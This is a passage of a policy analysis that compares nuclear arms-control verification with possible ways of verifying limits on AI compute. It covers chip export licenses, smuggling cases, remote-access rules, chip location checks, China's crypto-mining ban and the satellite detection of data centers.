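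The division between safe and dangerous relied partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with something that made it useless for bombs but not for power. Barnard and colleagues thought that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one licensed power reactor into a few weapons. Doubts arose almost immediately, and within two weeks of publication the government had convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to study the matter, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium works, and most power reactors now use such fuel, but plutonium is much harder to make useless for bombs. Because a license based on a wrong technical assumption would have lawfully given countries bomb material, the consultants wanted the Authority to keep revising the list.

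### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the consultants' plan but made one major change by insisting on punishment for violations. The consultants had deliberately not mentioned punishment, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

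In his speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for fixed penalties for offences that included running a dangerous plant without a license or against its terms. The five permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

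The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order. Countries would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs.

Gromyko objected to the American plan and refused to give up the veto. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee in July that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the proposed Authority as an international trust that American monopolies would run. He also answered the objection that a country might secretly break a ban on weapons, saying that this could happen with any treaty and that countries signed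 treaties all the same.

This answer leaves out how much one violation matters, since most treaties can survive a few breaches but a few hidden bombs could decide a war. The Soviet leaders seem to have recognized that their position looked weak. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents showing that a scientific adviser warned them in October that they appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved an addition to the Soviet proposals that called for permanent international control and special inspection bodies.

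On December 30, 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals. The vote was ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. According to a draft in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946), a ban on atomic weapons is an essential part of any control system but is not enough by itself. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

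The plan was never tried, so its failure is poor evidence about whether it would have worked. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States would not surrender its bombs before the controls were in place. No design for the Authority could have settled which country had to take the first risk.

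### Inspecting what countries declare

The system that governments eventually built leaves the dangerous plants under national control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries keep nuclear weapons and the other members promise not to acquire them. Those members may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, but they must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks it under arrangements called safeguards.

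Under IAEA safeguards, a plant's operator records how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors take their own measurements, seal containers and review camera footage. The agency tries to notice promptly if a country diverts a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

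In a large plant, normal measurement error can hide the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals make theft harder to hide, but they cannot make the accounts exact. Barnard and colleagues had this problem in mind when they doubted that inspectors could police a lawful plant.

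### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors visit its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. The declared material was all there. But during the 1980s Iraq also built a secret enrichment program, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. In principle the IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so.

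Iraq's main method used large magnets to separate the two forms of uranium. The United States had used the same method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, then abandoned it as too expensive. Western intelligence agencies knew about some of the Iraqi buildings but did not understand their purpose, partly because they did not expect anyone to use such an old technique. They learned what the buildings were for in 1991, after the Gulf War, when an Iraqi engineer defected and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June that year, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

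Iraq also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a single bomb within months, but the Gulf War stopped the work.

Iraq's program supports both sides of the 1946 argument. Iraq used lawful nuclear work to train staff and buy equipment, as Barnard and colleagues would have expected, and the inspectors who checked its declarations saw nothing wrong. But the consultants also thought the effort needed to make a bomb was so large that it "should be impossible to hide", and Iraq hid a program with thousands of workers for most of a decade. Even with a ban on all national enrichment plants, someone would still have had to recognize one.

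The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, workshops that make enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building at a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust. In 2003, samples from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building.

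The protocol restores part of the 1946 idea without putting any plant under international ownership. An undeclared workshop that makes enrichment equipment is a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors who find one do not have to prove that the owner wanted a bomb. The protocol is in force in more than 140 countries, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

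A ban on unlicensed AI clusters would work the same way, since an inspector would not have to find out what the chips were computing. But Barnard and colleagues could count on dangerous plants being rare, whereas large clusters are common and have many lawful owners. The register therefore has to be nearly complete before an unlisted cluster is good evidence of a violation.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

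In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about 15 kilotons. Seismometers around the world can easily detect an underground explosion of 150 kilotons, so neither country could hide a test near the limit, and the dispute was about how large the tests were.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of the shock, using formulas fitted to earlier tests. In these two widely used versions, Y is the yield in kilotons:

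Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y)

Eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

The formulas differ because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the cold, hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton test produces a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the Kazakh test would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

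American analysts knew they had to correct for the rock, but without calibrated Soviet tests they didn't know by how much. Several Soviet tests appeared to break the treaty if the correction was small, but not if it was larger. In 1984 the Reagan administration called some of them a likely violation. According to Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk article *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating kept the treaty stuck in the US Senate. Even after a correction, officials commonly quoted an uncertainty of a factor of two, so a test estimated at 250 kilotons might have been within the limit.

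The two governments reduced the uncertainty in 1988 by letting each other's scientists measure one explosion at each country's test site. The scientists put a cable in a hole near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, which gave the yield without relying on distant seismometers. New rules for such measurements allowed both countries to ratify the treaty, which entered into force in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test.

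### A ban at zero

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, so a country that detects one need not measure its size to prove a breach. A 10-kiloton test, lawful under the 1974 limit, would violate the ban. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but the treaty has not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The largest nuclear powers have instead observed voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s.

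The organization that monitors for nuclear tests detected all six that North Korea declared. Its head says the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Hansler and Atwood 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). That is about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and a three-hundredth of the old limit. A country could therefore have some chance of hiding a smaller test.

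A country could also muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In 1966 the United States exploded a 380-ton device in a cavity inside a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Few test sites have suitable salt, and a large cavity is harder to dig in hard rock.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of using this method at its Lop Nur test site on June 22, 2020, and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026), relaying Newsweek, reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said it did not look like an earthquake or the series of blasts typical of mining. The monitoring organization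 said it had found no event that day consistent with a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed its view. China said it observed its moratorium. A think tank studied satellite images of the tunnels but could not confirm or refute the American claim.

This signal cannot settle the matter, because the same tremor could come from a small chemical blast or from a nuclear test of the size the Americans described. If the Kazakh formula held for such a small explosion in Chinese rock, which is doubtful, a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to about 5 tonnes in solid rock, or almost 400 tonnes with muffling as effective as in Mississippi. Research may narrow the range. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot muffled tests.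 The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force.

Very small tests raise another problem, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States considers an experiment lawful if it is subcritical, meaning that the chain reaction dies out, and unlawful if it is supercritical, meaning that the reaction grows. A supercritical test can release less energy than the ordinary explosives that set it off, so a distant seismometer cannot distinguish it from a subcritical one. American officials have accused Russia of supercritical tests, which Russia denies. Yeaw argues that since nobody can detect such tests, "the treaty becomes basically a fig leaf", according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* (2026). That is an overstatement, because monitoring that misses tests of a few tonnes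 still detects the far larger ones that countries used to develop thermonuclear weapons. It is less clear how much a country gains from the tests it can hide.

### Drawing the line where instruments can read it

In 1960 the United States had proposed a limit in the units that seismometers record, a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Nobody would have needed to know the yield to prove a violation, and the two sides could have avoided the later argument about rock. But the limit would have applied unequally, since by the formulas above, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 11 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. A country could also have tested bigger bombs by muffling the explosions. The talks collapsed, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, but not underground.

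An AI compute threshold has the same difficulty as the 150-kiloton limit. The authority may know that a company is training a model but be unable to prove that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because the estimate, as with yield, depends on details that the inspected party controls. Chip counts and electricity use are easier to measure but only loosely related to the computation done. A total ban would avoid the need to measure compute, though companies could still hide forbidden runs among lawful computing. Treaty drafts for AI that borrow from nuclear agreements have to choose among these limits. If the authority can reliably find only clusters above 10 megawatts, a lower legal limit will lead to accusations that nobody can prove, and a limit at 10 megawatts is useful only if smaller clusters cannot train the models that governments fear.

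## Export licenses for AI chips and the trade that avoids them

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most capable AI chips to China, though it does not license training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Its officials can count chips, whereas an authority that limited training runs would have to estimate how many operations each run used. Chinese companies have still gained access to the chips. Smugglers brought some into China, and companies rented others in nearby countries, a practice that for years appeared to be legal.

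### How an export license works

An exporter first looks up the chip's classification, which depends mainly on its performance. The classification, the destination and the buyer determine whether the sale needs a license. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews everyone involved and the risk that the chips will end up in China or help a foreign military, according to Mondaq (2026). A company that resells chips from one foreign country to another may need a license too. The rules also cover chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

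BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American goods even where other buyers do not.

A company that breaks the rules can face a civil fine of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In criminal cases the fine can reach $1 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. If a smuggler's profit is half the value of a shipment and he keeps it when caught, then by the deterrence condition a fine of twice the value deters him only if the chance of detection is above 25%. Prison adds to the penalty, but only for people whom American courts can reach.

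BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no preference. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. If BIS refuses everyone, or exporters stop applying because they expect a refusal, the license requirement is a ban in practice. Officials can lift such a ban by changing how they review applications while keeping the license requirement, as they did for some chips in January 2026.

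### From the first controls to the H200

The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Whether a chip was restricted depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced that criterion with one based on performance density, and extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

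In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country. The United States and 18 allies and partners would have had almost unrestricted access to the chips, while countries under an American arms embargo would have had almost none. Dozens of countries in between would have had national quotas, which is why Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas were never tested.

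On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip and AMD sell its MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee. BIS carried this out in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips within limits on performance and memory speed, which Pillsbury describes. More advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, remain banned in practice.

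An exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The importer in China must screen its customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS therefore depends on a Chinese company to report its own customers' violations, much as the whaling commission depended on inspectors from each ship's home country.

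*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is roughly 6% of the world's computing capacity at the start of the year. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. If shipments begin, smuggling will be harder to prove. Until now, an H200 in a Chinese data center has been strong evidence of a violation, but once thousands are there legally, investigators will have to trace the individual chip.

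### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in a Malaysian data center by sending its data there and downloading the finished parameters.

BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it began requiring a license to export advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the rule covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand moved to China's neighbors as a result, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that training models for Chinese customers could be a sign of a forbidden military use, but it did not require a license for all such work.

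According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the commerce secretary in November 2026, citing press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. No court has ruled on those reports. Even if they are accurate, the companies may not have broken any rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule on renting remote access to advanced chips. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the public can still comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

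Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in other embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At full rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is far below what a company needs for the largest runs. It is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a license.

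BIS reviews these applications case by case, so this is a license rather than a ban. Several features make it harder to avoid:

- Data centers that share work count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of three linked buildings.
- The rule covers access through intermediaries, and applies to chips already in place if the operator later starts renting them to a Chinese company.
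- If a data center will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

Operators that already rent out this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers smuggling more likely there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

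| Export or use | Rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to China | License, presumption of denial |
| H200 chips to China | License, case-by-case review |
| Advanced chips to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | License |
| Advanced chips to an American company in Malaysia | No license, but monthly reports |
| Chips for a data center that rents more than 12 million units to a Chinese company | License, case-by-case review |
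| The same, but only for recommending products or content | No license, but the supplier must report it |

A company could use the exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, to hide training. It might rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and use half of them to train a language model. The supplier's report would show the declared purpose, but someone would still have to check what the chips were doing.

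The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had it. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal for years, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing. An operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice would have a reasonable defense.

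### What is known about smuggling

Because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used indirect evidence in 2025 to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000. The chips in that range would be enough for anywhere from one large cluster to dozens.

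Court cases make the bottom of the range look too low. In 2025 the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a case about at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips from one operation. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

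In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, that would be more than 60,000 chips at the same price. These are mostly accusations, and they may cover several years. They are also weak evidence of how likely smugglers are to be caught, because nobody knows how many others there were.

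The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials visited the company and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation but had announced no charges by mid-November 2026.

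On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were diverting chips or would do so. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The case became a political scandal because American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with her. CNN reported that officials disagreed about the evidence against her, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. China calls the accusation groundless, and neither the accusation nor the affair shows whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

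But the system works slowly. BIS listed Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and a company could finish several large training runs in that time.

### Control at the factory

Smugglers can split a shipment among many buyers, but only a few factories can make AI chips, so those factories are a useful place to check who is ordering them. Without such a check, a company barred from buying AI chips could design its own and have a front company order them from TSMC.

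In January 2025, BIS introduced a rule against evading export licenses for AI chips. It presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless the factory or the packaging company can show otherwise, or the designer has approval. BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome this presumption in November 2026.

Export licensing rules burden some lawful companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chip designers based in several countries, including Israel, cannot qualify for one kind of authorization and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

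Congress may extend the controls to more chipmaking equipment. The proposed MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of these tools to China and impose American rules on the allies' companies if negotiations fail. Lawmakers have softened one part of the bill, so companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be completely banned from doing so.

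Checks at the factory cannot prevent a lawful buyer from reselling the chips. Export controls will also become less effective if China learns to make enough advanced chips of its own. Some treaty proposals would go further than export controls by limiting chip production itself.

### Registries and location checks

A government could track chips after they leave the factory by keeping a registry. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every owner would report when it sold, moved or scrapped the chip. An inspector could then check the chips in a building against the registry. An electronic identity inside a chip is harder to transfer than the identity cards for ivory carvings, which dealers could reuse because the cards were separate from the carvings. American export rules do not yet require such a registry. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their AI chip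 imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A location check can show whether a chip has moved between inspections. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away.

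Suppose a chip is supposed to be in a Malaysian data center 300 kilometers from a server in Singapore. From there, its reply to the server takes at least 3 milliseconds, and perhaps 5 in practice. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can only add delay, so he cannot make a distant chip appear close.

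This check has several gaps. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, and the authority then learns only that it has stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks. Someone who extracts the secret key can respond from another device. Chips already in China may lack the necessary software. The check also does not show who is using a chip remotely or what it is computing, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

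Nvidia and other companies once argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. In late 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to install its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small part of the world's supply. Nvidia also has an interest in the result, since it sold the chips and wants to sell more.

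The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to China or other countries of concern. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's site, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits are of little use unless they are random or at very short notice. The models of inspection games support this objection. If a visit were announced in advance, an owner who had sold 1,000 chips to a smuggler could borrow replacements for it, unless the inspector checked serial numbers.

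Eastland, citing unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defense bill. None was law yet. The AI OVERWATCH Act would replace the presumption of denial for the most advanced chips with a ban written into law. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. The act would also restrict remote access.

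### Where the leaks come from

BIS was refusing almost all applications to export the best chips to China in those years, so the license requirement was in practice a ban. Smugglers had no licensed shipments to China in which to hide their own, and a written ban would probably have led to much the same smuggling.

Their cover came from countries where companies could import chips without a license. Until November 2026, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia needed one only if it had ties to China or another restricted country, so BIS had no applications to examine or conditions to enforce for other buyers. A shipment bound for China looked like any other. Licensing these sales gives BIS a record of each buyer before the chips leave, which should reduce masking, as the register of lawful clusters did in the earlier example. A ban on all exports to the region would remove the cover completely, but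 it would also eliminate the data centers that use the chips lawfully.

A gap in the export rules let companies rent chips in data centers abroad. Companies that thought this was legal had no reason to hide it, and more inspectors would not have stopped them. For a company that wanted a large cluster, renting was probably easier than smuggling, since a data center abroad could offer Nvidia's support and a reliable power supply. It is unclear whether renting or smuggling supplied more computing, because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies rarely name their customers.

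Enforcement was weak even where the rules were clear. Before the Megaspeed listing, BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* repeats a Reuters report that the government had held off adding more than 100 other companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid tension with Beijing. Officials had already flagged these companies as security risks, so better detection would not have helped. The government also takes a share of the revenue from H200 sales it approves, which gives it a financial reason to grant licenses.

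The November rule closes much of the gap in coverage, but it gives BIS more work. The agency now has to judge applications from five more countries and find out who is behind the customers of data centers worldwide. If it approves most applications without checking them, smugglers will be able to hide behind licensed sales instead of unlicensed ones. BIS also depends on operators to come forward, so it will miss data centers that nobody reports.

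## Finding data centers that nobody declared

Export licenses affect who can buy AI chips, but an authority that limits training also has to find chips people already own. The closest precedent is China's 2021 ban on using computers to mine Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Five years later, China still had an estimated 12% of the world's Bitcoin mining.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

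Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess numbers until one fits a condition in Bitcoin's rules. The successful miner earns new coins. The number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures the computing power of one miner or the whole network. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the rewards. The pool's operator can see each member's internet address.

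A research group at Cambridge University used addresses from four mining pools to estimate where bitcoin miners were. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a campaign against cryptocurrency to control financial risk (Fortune, 2021). Crackdowns on miners followed, and then a blanket ban in September (Forkast, 2022).

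The table gives estimates of China's share of the world's hashrate. The estimates up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge group, including one for June 2021 reported in CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The later ones come from Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners.

| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
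| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| January 2026 | 11.7% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

The estimate that China had no mining was almost certainly wrong. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls it unlikely that miners found or built enough hidden sites in a single month to go from nothing to 22% of the world's mining. More probably, many had kept mining through foreign proxy services, which made their machines appear to be abroad, and then grew confident enough to use Chinese proxies. Proxies would also explain why Germany seemed to have 3% of the world's mining and Ireland 2%, although the Centre knew of no significant mining in either country. The four pools also covered only about 37% of the network, so the estimates depend on how typical their members were.

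Proxies cannot disguise the network's total hashrate, because anyone can estimate it from how often the network finds a valid guess. On June 27, 2021, the total fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second, less than a third of the level it regained by December, so many Chinese machines did stop for a time. Some went abroad, and Kazakhstan's share of the total rose from 8% in April to 18% in August. But the Cambridge data imply that within months of the ban, China's reported mining was back to about its level during the crackdown, with 40 exahashes a second in January 2022 compared with 41 in June 2021.

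The miners who stayed used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Many had experience moving, because before the ban miners took their machines to Sichuan every rainy season for the cheap hydropower and back to Xinjiang in the dry season. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% within one season, so a list of mining sites made in the spring would have been badly out of date by the summer.

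Luxor's estimates use sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them, as well as pool data, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Sales can reveal what internet addresses do not. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that the public figures give no breakdown within China, but people in the trade had described shipments of machines to Xinjiang.

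China's hashrate fell from 125 to 115 exahashes a second over the past year, and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the fall to enforcement in Xinjiang. But the price of Bitcoin also halved after October 2025, which led miners in many countries to switch off old machines, so it is unclear how much enforcement contributed. China's hashrate is still nearly three times what it was in June 2021, though newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

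The survival of mining in China does not show how much the police could find if they tried. Hashrate Index describes some of the mining as "semi-tolerated", so local officials may know about sites and leave them alone. In Venezuela, a more extreme case, the government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, but a specialist cited by Philpot says the state itself runs most of the country's mining.

### Why miners are harder to find than AI developers

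Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently, so a miner can spread a thousand of them across a hundred sheds and lose almost nothing. In ordinary AI training, thousands of chips update one model together and constantly exchange results, so developers want them in one building with very fast connections. A developer can also split a run across several smaller sites, but with some loss of efficiency.

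Miners can also use an unreliable power supply. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, says that mines can power down instantly and that the AI sites replacing them cannot yet do so. AI sites are also much more expensive. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, reports that the investment firm CoinShares estimates infrastructure costs of $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for mining and $8 million to $15 million for AI. The infrastructure for a 10-megawatt AI site would therefore cost $80 million to $150 million. Adding 10,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would bring the total to about $400 million, all of which the owner could lose if the authority found the site.

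A cryptocurrency miner earns coins every day and may keep the ones already mined after a police raid. An AI developer gets much less from half a training run, so a raid that seizes the unfinished model takes away most of the gain.

Hidden training is in one respect harder to notice than hidden Bitcoin mining. The Bitcoin network reveals how much computing all the miners are doing, so researchers knew that many machines were running even when they could not locate them. Nobody can observe the world's total AI training, and a developer who never releases a model may leave no public sign that the model exists.

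### What satellites and electricity meters can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect AI data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much worse below that size. The main clue is the cooling equipment.

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, usually through tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual.

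A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which look like long metal boxes and are also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt figure with results from a program by Joshua Clymer that detects data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program detected every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

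Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest site it missed was only 3.2 megawatts, so the test also doesn't show whether detection fails at 4 megawatts or at 9. False alarms matter too. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 buildings, investigators would have 1,000 buildings to rule out.

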